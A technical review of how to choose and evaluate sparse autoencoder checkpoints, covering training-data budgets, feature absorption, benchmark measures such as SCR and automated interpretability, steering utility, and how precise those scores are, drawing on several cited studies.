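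Automated interpretability scores may also differ little between checkpoints. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE with partly frozen components scored 0.88 on average, and a fully trained one scored 0.90. If restricting what the SAE can learn lowers the score by only 0.02, the last few checkpoints of a normal run probably differ by much less.

Chanin uses the twelve shorter runs to compare the effects of the snapshot and the random seed, dividing the variance of each score into three parts. The analysis covers the nine snapshots of each run from 60 million tokens onwards.

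| Measure | Matryoshka variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The last column combines real improvement over training with jitter, so a high share doesn't mean the measure ranks checkpoints well. The bottom row is more informative. For ordinary sparse probing, the random seed accounts for about three times as much variance as the checkpoint, so retraining from another seed would probably change the score more than switching checkpoints. The seed has almost no effect on squared error. The percentages are rough because each variant has only three seeds.

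Training the sixteen SAEs took Chanin about 84 hours on a high-end GPU, and he estimates that evaluating all their snapshots took 500 to 650 hours.

### Training on less data

Ghosh and colleagues trained separate SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations rather than following one SAE over time. They used three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations the language model produced. Each comparison uses the SAE trained on 500 million activations as the reference.

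Ghosh and colleagues give an inconsistent account of the number of training steps, which matters here. They write that they kept the 500-million configuration and the number of optimisation steps fixed, and that training used each selected activation only once. These statements can't both be true at their stated batch size of 2,048. One pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps, while one pass over 5 million takes about 2,400. Each of the 5 million activations would have to be used about 100 times to fill 244,000 steps.

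The L0 figures show that the small runs did not simply stop early in the long schedule. The sparsity coefficient increases over the first 5,000 steps, so a ReLU run with a final coefficient of 0.060 would have reached only about 0.03 if it had stopped after 2,400 steps. SAEs with a coefficient of about 0.03 have an L0 of about 270, but the SAE trained on 5 million activations had an L0 of 83, almost the same as the reference's 84. The small runs must therefore have been longer than a single pass or had their own, shorter schedule.

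If the runs reused activations, the experiment measures the effect of training on less varied data for the same number of steps, but if the schedule was shorter, it measures the combined effect of less data and fewer steps. In either case, the runs almost certainly completed the learning-rate decay, which begins after 80% of training.

A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and k = 80 reconstructed almost as well when trained on 50 million activations as the reference, which was trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was 97.9% with 5 million activations, 98.5% with both 25 million and 50 million, and 98.7% with 500 million. The SAE trained on 5 million is further behind than these percentages suggest, because it left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, compared with 1.3% for the reference.

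Automated interpretability scores were less consistent. The averages below come from Ghosh and colleagues' scores for individual SAEs, which use random samples of activations.

| Language model and SAE design | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ReLU (12 SAEs per budget) | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Gemma, BatchTopK (4) | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.808 | 0.811 |
| Gemma, Matryoshka (4) | 0.808 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.828 |
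| Gemma, JumpReLU (4) | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.791 |
| Pythia, ReLU with 16,384 latents (6) | 0.689 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.724 |
| Qwen, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (6) | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.844 |

For ReLU SAEs, the average rises with every increase in training data. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, nearly all the gain comes by 25 million activations. In paired tests on the Gemma ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the reference is significantly better than the SAEs trained on 5 million activations, but not significantly different from those trained on 50 million.

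The Qwen results are the best evidence in this study that more data can make automated interpretability worse. All six SAEs trained on 25 million activations scored higher on automated interpretability than their references, although none had a higher loss recovered. Scores were 0.026 to 0.032 higher for the three SAEs with k = 160 and 0.001 to 0.013 higher for those with k = 80. These results come from one language model with one SAE per setting, so they need replication, but their consistent direction makes them hard to dismiss.

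### More data and more absorption

The absorption scores are more worrying for minimum-loss selection. A lower score means more absorption. On Gemma, ReLU SAEs trained on 500 million activations scored on average 0.098 lower than those trained on 5 million, 0.053 lower than those trained on 25 million, and 0.030 lower than those trained on 50 million. All three differences are highly significant, and loss recovered improved over the same range. In one ReLU SAE on Pythia, the absorption score fell from 0.793 to 0.615 as the training data increased, while the automated interpretability score rose from 0.708 to 0.733.

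Changes in L0 don't seem to explain the increase in absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, but in some of the wide ReLU SAEs, absorption increased even though L0 rose. In one of them, L0 rose from 304 to 378 between the smallest and largest training budgets, while the absorption score fell from 0.707 to 0.564 (a lower score means more absorption).

This fits the theoretical example in which an SAE first learns two features and then absorbs one into the other for a small further reduction in loss. But it doesn't show that absorption increases during a single run, because the SAEs come from separate runs. The result also depends on the SAE's design. On average, BatchTopK SAEs showed no significant change, and all four Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma had less absorption with 500 million activations than with 5 million. Chanin left absorption out of his audit because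 he considers it a diagnostic for one problem rather than a measure of general quality. The dense series of snapshots therefore doesn't include the measure most likely to show a late decline.

SCR also fell with more data in some of the same SAEs. For the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma, it dropped from 0.33–0.38 at the smallest budget to 0.20–0.26 at the largest. The drop was much smaller or absent in the narrower SAEs, and the test across all BatchTopK SAEs was not significant. Still, the change is in the same direction as the decline in Chanin's BatchTopK runs.

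### Similar loss, different latents

Ghosh and colleagues also compared individual latents with those of the reference. They paired the latents one to one by encoder direction, and then again by decoder direction. A latent counts as strongly matched if both methods give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both directions. The results for Gemma are:

| SAE and criterion | 5M | 25M | 50M |
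|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, same partner both times | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| BatchTopK, strongly matched | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU, same partner both times | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| ReLU, strongly matched | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Having the same partner both times is a weak criterion. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the smaller budget responded to medical topics, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a very similar pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

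Some of the agreement probably comes from how the SAEs were initialized. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights.

A BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations reconstructs almost as well as the reference, but about 71% of its latents have no strong match in the reference. Two quite different sets of latents can therefore have nearly the same loss. The reference's latents aren't necessarily better, since an unmatched latent may be just as easy to interpret.

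The percentages should also be compared with a ceiling, such as the agreement between two SAEs that both trained on 500 million activations. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% of features overlapped between SAEs trained from different random starting points. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 29% here, but it suggests that agreement can fall far short of 100% even between complete runs.

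### Choosing data for diversity

In their last experiment, Ghosh and colleagues changed which activations the SAE was trained on instead of how many. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected. The resulting set is more varied than a random one and contains more activations of unusual length. At equal budgets, SAEs trained on these sets had higher automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstruction was generally worse.

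Farthest-point sampling gave a higher loss and more interpretable features, but a difference in sparsity could explain much of both changes. For the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents, k = 80 and 50 million activations, it raised automated interpretability from 0.835 to 0.853 and lowered the measured L0 from 80 to 58. Sparser SAEs often score higher on automated interpretability and usually reconstruct less well. The experiment would be more convincing if the SAEs had the same L0 on ordinary text.

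### A checkpoint from a long run and a completed short run

Two findings on automated interpretability seem to conflict. On the same layer of Gemma, Chanin found that the score kept rising over 1.5 billion tokens, while Ghosh and colleagues found almost no difference between 50 million and 500 million activations for BatchTopK SAEs. This is probably partly because they measured different things.

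A checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved while the SAE is still training at the full learning rate. Each batch moves the weights noticeably, so they keep shifting around a good solution without settling on it. Learning-rate decay at the end of a run lets them settle. A completed short run has gone through this decay, but a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not, even if both SAEs have seen the same number of tokens.

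If settling improves automated interpretability, a completed run on 50 million activations will score higher than a checkpoint taken at 50 million tokens in a longer run. Its score will be closer to the final SAE's, so comparing completed runs will show a smaller benefit from more data than comparing checkpoints within one run. Both findings could then be correct. However, nobody seems to have measured how much settling affects the score, and Chanin's long runs have only three snapshots after the decay begins.

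Noise probably accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. The averages for BatchTopK SAEs with 50 and 500 million activations differ by only 0.003, and each comes from four SAEs. Differences between separately trained SAEs could easily hide a slow rise, which repeated snapshots of one SAE would show more clearly. The two studies also used different training text and different values of k.

None of this fully explains the Qwen results, where the SAEs trained on the most data had the lowest average. Chanin tested only Gemma, so automated interpretability may keep improving on Gemma but peak early on some other models.

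Chanin's SAEs almost allow a direct test of settling. His long Matryoshka run has a snapshot at 300 million tokens, taken at the full learning rate, and his shorter Matryoshka runs, which also use k = 100, finish their learning rate decay at the same token count. But the long run uses three fixed group sizes and the shorter runs draw theirs at random, so a difference in score could come from the group sizes or the decay. A cleaner test would be to restart training from a mid-run checkpoint, decay the learning rate over a short period, and compare the SAE before and after.

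For the same reason, comparing a mid-run checkpoint with the final one is not a fair test of whether extra training improves the features. The final SAE has trained longer, but its weights have also had a chance to settle. An earlier checkpoint could have less absorption and still score worse because its weights are noisier.

### Minimum loss against best score

No published study appears to directly compare the minimum-loss checkpoint of an SAE training run with the best-scoring one. Karvonen and colleagues report when their scores level off, Chanin reports trends and noise, and Ghosh and colleagues compare separate SAEs. None of them selects one checkpoint by lowest loss and another by best score, then tests both on a measure not used to select them.

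Chanin's long runs suggest that in such a study on Gemma, the minimum-loss checkpoint would be at or near the end of training. The checkpoints that score best on automated interpretability, probing or RAVEL would probably be close to it, though the exact choice would depend partly on jitter. The runs also suggest that choosing by SCR, or by TPP with 50 or more latents removed, would favour a much earlier checkpoint. Whether absorption would worsen is unclear, because the evidence that it does comes from separate SAEs, mostly of the older ReLU design.

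The comparison would require no new training. Chanin has published the snapshots of all sixteen SAEs and has already scored them on six of the benchmark's tests. Someone could choose one checkpoint from each run by squared error and another by automated interpretability, then compare the two with sae-probes, his most reliable measure. The absorption score would require running one more test on each snapshot.

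## Comparisons of finished autoencoders

Most of the evidence on whether SAEs with better reconstruction also have better features comes from finished SAEs rather than checkpoints. Researchers train many SAEs with different designs, widths and levels of sparsity, score each one after training, and check whether those that reconstruct activations best also have the best features. The comparison is fair only between SAEs with a similar L0, because sparsity affects reconstruction and most of the other scores.

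A pattern across finished SAEs may not hold for the checkpoints of one run, which share a design, a width and usually a value of λ or k. For example, finished Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations worse than BatchTopK SAEs but do better on several direct measures, probably because their latents are in nested groups. The same pattern appears on synthetic data. But within Chanin's long runs, a Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction and sparse probing scores improved together.

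Comparisons of finished SAEs can still refute the general claim that a lower loss means better features. They also show which scores change with sparsity, which matters in any run where L0 drifts.

### Seven designs

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used seven designs: ReLU (with the L1 penalty), TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, while P-anneal gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to L0. The SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in scores.

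At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the highest loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these gaps nearly closed, but P-anneal and ReLU still scored lower than the others.

Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth on reconstruction, but Karvonen and colleagues report that the widest ones did best on five of the suite's eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead was 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Anyone choosing a design by reconstruction would therefore have rejected the one that separated concepts best.

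In a March 2025 update to the benchmark's web page, Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on sparse probing and warn that their advantage may shrink or disappear at smaller widths. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often did no better than other designs, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. The researchers suspect that a model this small represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for SCR to work well.

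Without Matryoshka SAEs, the case against choosing by reconstruction is weaker. ReLU SAEs were clearly the worst on loss recovered and on most tests of their features, including absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, although wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores of all. The other five designs were mainly intended to improve reconstruction, but the direct measures often did not distinguish between them. When they did, the ranking sometimes differed from the ranking on reconstruction. For example, P-anneal SAEs had consistently less absorption than Gated SAEs but lower loss recovered.

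Much worse reconstruction looks like a warning sign, but slightly better reconstruction is nearly uninformative about how interpretable the features are. The same may be true of small advantages among the last few checkpoints of a run.

In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had unusually little absorption. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better training recipe, and the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the original SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead. A latent that never fires can't take over part of what another latent detects, so a badly trained SAE can score well on this test. This comparison is more like choosing between checkpoints than a comparison of designs is, because the basic design stayed the same while the quality of training changed. When selecting checkpoints by absorption,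 it helps to count the dead latents as well.

### Wider dictionaries

Widening an SAE improves some scores and worsens others. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most designs.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting explains the pattern. A narrow SAE might have one latent for dogs, while a wider one has separate latents for terriers, poodles and sheepdogs. A judge can describe the specific latents more easily, which raises automated interpretability. But the concept "dog" is now spread across many latents, so removing 20 may leave much of it in place. Part of the fall in SCR could also occur because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider SAE. To check this, the researchers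 removed between 5 and 500 latents, and wider SAEs still tended to do worse. The exceptions in their plots were Matryoshka SAEs, which had the highest scores, and ReLU SAEs, which had the lowest.

Incomplete training may also have contributed, because every SAE was trained on the same amount of data regardless of width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-2 small grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.6. By that rule, an SAE with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens. The widest SAEs in *SAEBench* may therefore have been further from convergence than the narrowest.

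The trends continue in Gemma Scope, a separate public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, with up to a million latents per SAE. On both the 2B and the 9B model, wider SAEs scored higher on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Gao and colleagues had earlier reported that larger SAEs were generally better on all their measures of quality, none of which tested for absorption.

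Width doesn't change during a run, but Ghosh and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs trained on more data, like wider SAEs, had better reconstruction, higher automated interpretability and more absorption. Agreement between the loss and an automated interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint has little absorption.

### No single best L0

Sparsity also affects the measures differently. The table summarises the trends in *SAEBench*, including the results for Gemma Scope.

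| Measure | Wider SAE (most designs) | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Absorption | Worse | Better |
| SCR | Worse | Often best at moderate L0 |
| TPP | Worse | Better |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Often best at moderate L0 |

RAVEL scores also rose with L0, and both RAVEL and TPP were best above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in each active latent. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate for the same layer of Gemma, based on the similarity of decoder directions, was somewhat higher, at about 200. Karvonen and colleagues also decline to merge the eight measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide conflicts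 between the measures.

A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had found that measures moved in opposite directions in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. They explained each latent with short token patterns, some with wildcards, and checked how well the patterns predicted where the latent fired. They also probed for 61 labelled concepts, using the best single latent for each, and measured ablation sparsity, which is high if switching off a latent affects only a few of the model's output tokens. As L0 rose, the token patterns became worse explanations, but probing and ablation sparsity improved. These trends broke down at the highest L0, 512, where many latents fired on a large share of all tokens.

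A conflict like this could arise if the measures favor different kinds of latents. A latent that fires rarely and only on one phrase is easy to describe. But a labelled concept such as positive sentiment appears in many phrases, and a latent has to fire on all of them to detect it. An SAE that allows more latents to be active at once has room for such a broad latent alongside the narrow ones.

More recent results on automated interpretability fit the general trend. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, compared SAEs with k = 32 and k = 128 on Gemma 2 2B. For both TopK and BatchTopK, the less sparse SAE (k = 128) tended to be less interpretable. The experiment was small, covering only these two values of k on one layer.

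The same work gives a counterexample. HierarchicalTopK, the design that Balagansky and colleagues propose, averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the strongest two, and so on up to K:

L = (1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j strongest latents, and j runs from 1 to K. An SAE trained this way with K = 128 had almost the same automated interpretability score with 128 active latents as with 32. Its reconstructions were also as good as or better than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each level of sparsity. So interpretability doesn't have to fall as L0 rises. It depends partly on the loss, which here favors latents that are useful even when few others are active.

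These effects matter for choosing a checkpoint when the sparsity coefficient rises throughout a run, because later checkpoints are then sparser. Late checkpoints would tend to score higher on automated interpretability, and early ones on TPP and RAVEL, even if the latents were otherwise no better or worse.

### Lower language-model loss

Someone could also choose a checkpoint by loss recovered, which ordinary SAE training doesn't optimise directly. End-to-end training does this by adding a KL divergence term to the training loss. The term measures how much the language model's predictions change when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. The method takes a lot of compute because every training step runs the language model both with and without the SAE.

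Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested a cheaper version that adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. Its loss is:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The program resets α on every batch so that the two terms are equal. This keeps the loss on its usual scale, but it also makes L always equal to the squared error. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.001, α is 200 and L is ½ (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2. If the KL divergence then halves, α doubles and L is still 0.2. Anyone choosing a checkpoint from this stage would need to record the KL divergence separately.

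The short fine-tuning stage closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original language model and the model using the SAE's reconstruction. Karvonen also fine-tuned finished SAEs from *SAEBench* for 15 million tokens and scored them again to see whether their latents improved too. ReLU SAEs did substantially better on sparse probing and RAVEL but worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs showed smaller, less consistent changes, mostly in the opposite direction. They improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.

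This experiment is closer to checkpoint selection than the comparison of seven designs because it scores the same SAE before and after a little more training. Selecting by prediction loss would always have kept the fine-tuned version, even though some of its scores were worse. An important difference from an ordinary run is that the objective changed near the end.

The fine-tuning may have improved the loss much more than the scores because it mostly corrected a simple error. Karvonen repeated the fine-tuning while restricting the change in the SAE's weights to rank 2, which allows only a very simple adjustment. Even this restricted version gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Better predictions therefore don't require the SAE to learn many new features.

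The mismatch between prediction loss and benchmark scores was clearer with full end-to-end training. Karvonen trained one group of SAEs end to end for 500 million tokens and another on squared error for 475 million tokens, followed by the fine-tuning stage. The two groups had similar prediction losses, but the end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. The two groups had apparently learned different features that preserve the language model's predictions about equally well.

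He suggests that the lower scores may come from training on consecutive tokens of the same text, which end-to-end training requires, instead of on shuffled activations. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the SAEs trained on squared error in this comparison used the same unshuffled data. He also suggests that end-to-end SAEs may represent the language model's computation more faithfully, but in a form that scores lower on these tests. If so, the SAEs with lower scores might be better for tracing how a model produces an answer.

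In ordinary training, squared error and prediction loss probably favour similar checkpoints. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relationship between the two across SAEs of different widths at a fixed L0. The choice between the two losses matters more when the final stage of training includes the KL divergence.

### Interpretability and steering

Interpretability scores might be worth selecting on if they predicted how useful an SAE is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this for steering, which means changing a language model's output by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations:

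x′ = x + α m d

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, m is a typical scale for that latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. Adding the direction of a "cake" latent should make the model's output mention cake.

The comparison covers 90 SAEs, with 30 trained on each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each set of 30 has one SAE for every combination of five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. All 90 SAEs have about 16,000 latents. The interpretability measure is the *SAEBench* automated interpretability score over 1,000 latents per SAE.

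For the steering score, the researchers picked 100 of those latents and used each one to steer the model's answers to ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best of six steering strengths, then scored the answers to the other five. A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

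Wang and colleagues compared the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores using Kendall's τb, a rank correlation that is 1 if both scores rank the SAEs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all 90 SAEs, τb was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

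Part of this weak relationship may come from the test. The judge checks whether the output expresses the concept in the latent's written description. If the description is wrong, the latent gets a low steering score even when it changes the output strongly and consistently. Latents that are hard to describe are therefore at a disadvantage on both scores.

Many latents have little effect on the output at all, so the researchers also looked for those that do. They amplified one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence:

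ΔC = −log p(after) + log p(before)

In the version they used, p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a latent lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, ΔC is log 2, or about 0.69. They ranked the latents by the size of this change in either direction, tested several groups from the ranking, and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

Selecting latents this way more than doubled the average steering score on every model, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen, and 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues describe the result as 52.5% better than the strongest earlier selection method. The 52.5 is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' improvements over unselected latents. Dividing the new method's average score by the earlier method's gives an advantage of 13% to 41%, depending on the model.

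After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). The table shows the correlation at each level of sparsity, with 15 SAEs per row.

| Approximate L0 | τb before selecting latents | τb after selecting latents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
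| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the first value before selection is statistically significant, so the rows are too noisy to show exactly where the relationship disappears. Still, interpretability seems to predict steering best in sparse SAEs, which include most SAEs in use. In their 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.069 after selection, but it is between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering rather than the steering score itself.

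The near-zero correlation shows only that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best latents steer. It doesn't show that clear latents steer no better than obscure ones, because the interpretability score still describes a sample from the whole SAE, while the new steering score covers only the selected latents. An SAE with mostly obscure latents could contain a few that are clear and steer well. Choosing the best group for each SAE also adds noise, which would weaken any real correlation.

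The study is also limited as evidence about checkpoints because each row of the table mixes five designs and three language models, and no comparison holds both the model and the design fixed. It also doesn't test whether reconstruction predicts steering any better. Someone who wants a checkpoint for steering should therefore measure steering on the candidates instead of relying on the loss or an interpretability score.

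### Simple baselines

Even the best checkpoint may be less useful than a method without an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baselines beat SAEs on several tasks in their suite. On the sparse probing tasks, for example, an ordinary probe trained on Pythia-1B's full activation vector was 94% accurate. The best single latent of the public Gemma SAE averaged only 72% in Chanin's measurements. These figures come from different language models, and a probe on the whole vector has an obvious advantage over one limited to a single latent. But someone who only wants to detect a known concept has no reason to accept that limit.

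Steering gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues take their steering test from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Selecting latents by their effect on the output narrows the gap by an unknown amount, and the new scores of 0.29 to 0.40 are still low on a scale that ends at 2.

These baselines usually need someone to name the concept in advance, and a probe also needs labelled examples. An SAE can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, and for that use, clear latents matter more than accuracy on known concepts.

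## Tests of the interpretability scores themselves

Choosing a checkpoint by an interpretability score makes sense only if the score measures interpretability and is precise enough to distinguish nearly identical checkpoints. Precision is easier to test, because it only requires scoring the same SAE several times.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Most of the scores depend partly on chance. Automated interpretability, for example, samples latents and texts at random, and the language model that judges them may give different answers each time. To measure this variation, Chanin ran each test five times on the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has about 65,000 latents. Only the test's random seed changed between runs, so all the variation comes from the test.

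| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

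The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that is statistically significant at the 5% level. TPP is even less precise at its standard setting of 10 latents removed. Its mean is 0.025 and its standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest significant difference, about 0.04, is larger than the mean score.

In the Qwen experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the SAEs trained on 25 million activations beat their references on automated interpretability by more than the threshold of 0.016 at k = 160, but by less than that at k = 80. SCR fell by well over its threshold of 0.031 during Chanin's two BatchTopK runs, so noise in the test doesn't explain the fall.

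The more checkpoints someone compares, the more likely it is that at least one difference will pass the thresholds by chance. Suppose a run has 20 equally good checkpoints and someone compares the last one with each of the others. At the 5% level, about one of the 19 comparisons will show a "reliable" difference by chance. The thresholds also account only for noise in the test, so a "reliable" difference may still come from the jitter between snapshots.

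Chanin repeated the test on three other public SAEs, for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, and found a similar pattern. He also scored the same 1,000 latents every time instead of drawing a new sample. This cut the standard deviation of the automated interpretability score from 0.004 to 0.002 on the first SAE, but made little or no difference on the other three.

### How to calculate the threshold

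If each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 σ, because their variances add. If σ is known exactly, 95% of differences due to chance would fall within 1.96 × √2 σ, or 2.77σ, of zero.

But Chanin has only an estimate, s, from five runs. To allow for errors in that estimate, he replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

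smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true σ, with a 95% interval from about 0.6s to 2.9s. The value of s also differs by a factor of up to about two between the four SAEs, so anyone making a close decision should measure s on their own SAE.

Scoring each SAE several times and averaging the results lowers the threshold. For S runs per SAE, the formula is:

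smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

Here t comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The paper rounds the result to 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but its formula gives 2.27s and 1.46s. Treating σ as known exactly would give the 1.6. For automated interpretability, three runs per SAE would therefore lower the threshold from 0.016 to about 0.009, not to 0.006.

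With two runs per SAE, the formula gives a threshold of 4.30s, which is higher than the threshold for a single run. This happens because its degrees of freedom are based on estimating s from the runs being compared, and two runs per SAE give a very poor estimate. If the researcher instead estimates s from five separate runs, as in the single-run rule, the degrees of freedom stay at four, and the thresholds are 2.78s for two runs, 2.27s for three and 1.76s for five.

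### Scoring damaged SAEs

A precise score can still be insensitive to serious faults. Chanin made two damaged versions of the other public Gemma SAE, which has about 16,000 latents. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and set the firing threshold so that L0 stayed at about 125. He used fewer datasets than usual for some tests and only 200 latents for automated interpretability, so the scores below are comparable with each other but not with those above.

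| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder lowers RAVEL, SCR and TPP to the level obtained with random weights. The three earlier scores hardly change, as expected, because they depend only on the encoder.

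The random SAE scores 0.694 on automated interpretability, but a judge who always answers "no" can get 0.71, so the descriptions of random latents apparently didn't help at all. The random SAE's score is more useful as the bottom of the scale than as evidence that random latents are interpretable. A well-trained SAE scores only about 0.10 higher, and a difference of 0.016 is about a sixth of that range. Sparse probing has a high floor for a different reason. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5, but among 16,000 random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept.

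Normal training will not produce a checkpoint with a shuffled decoder, and even a loose reconstruction requirement would exclude one. When selecting on a score that ignores the decoder, the real danger is smaller decoder faults. For example, mixing correlated features at a low L0 reduces reconstruction error, so a checkpoint with this fault would pass the reconstruction requirement. Automated interpretability and probing would detect the fault only to the extent that it also changed which inputs activate the latents.

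The decoder matters most to someone who plans to steer the language model or remove concepts from its activations, since both use the decoder directions. If a score doesn't take those directions into account, two checkpoints could score the same even if one is much better for steering. An encoder-only score is more suitable for someone who only wants to know which texts activate a latent.

### Comparing scores with known features

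To rank checkpoints, a score must track smaller differences in quality than the gross faults in damaged SAEs. To test this, Chanin ranked his 35 synthetic SAEs by each score and by their ground-truth scores, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

Synthetic activations have no text, so the tests had to be adapted. Each probing task tests whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, is present. Instead of four professions, TPP uses groups of four features that share a parent. SCR uses pairs of features from different trees, with one as the target and the other as the unwanted correlation. Automated interpretability and RAVEL require real language, so this experiment can't test them.

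| Score | Correlation with GT-MCC (directions) | Correlation with GT-F1 (firing) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
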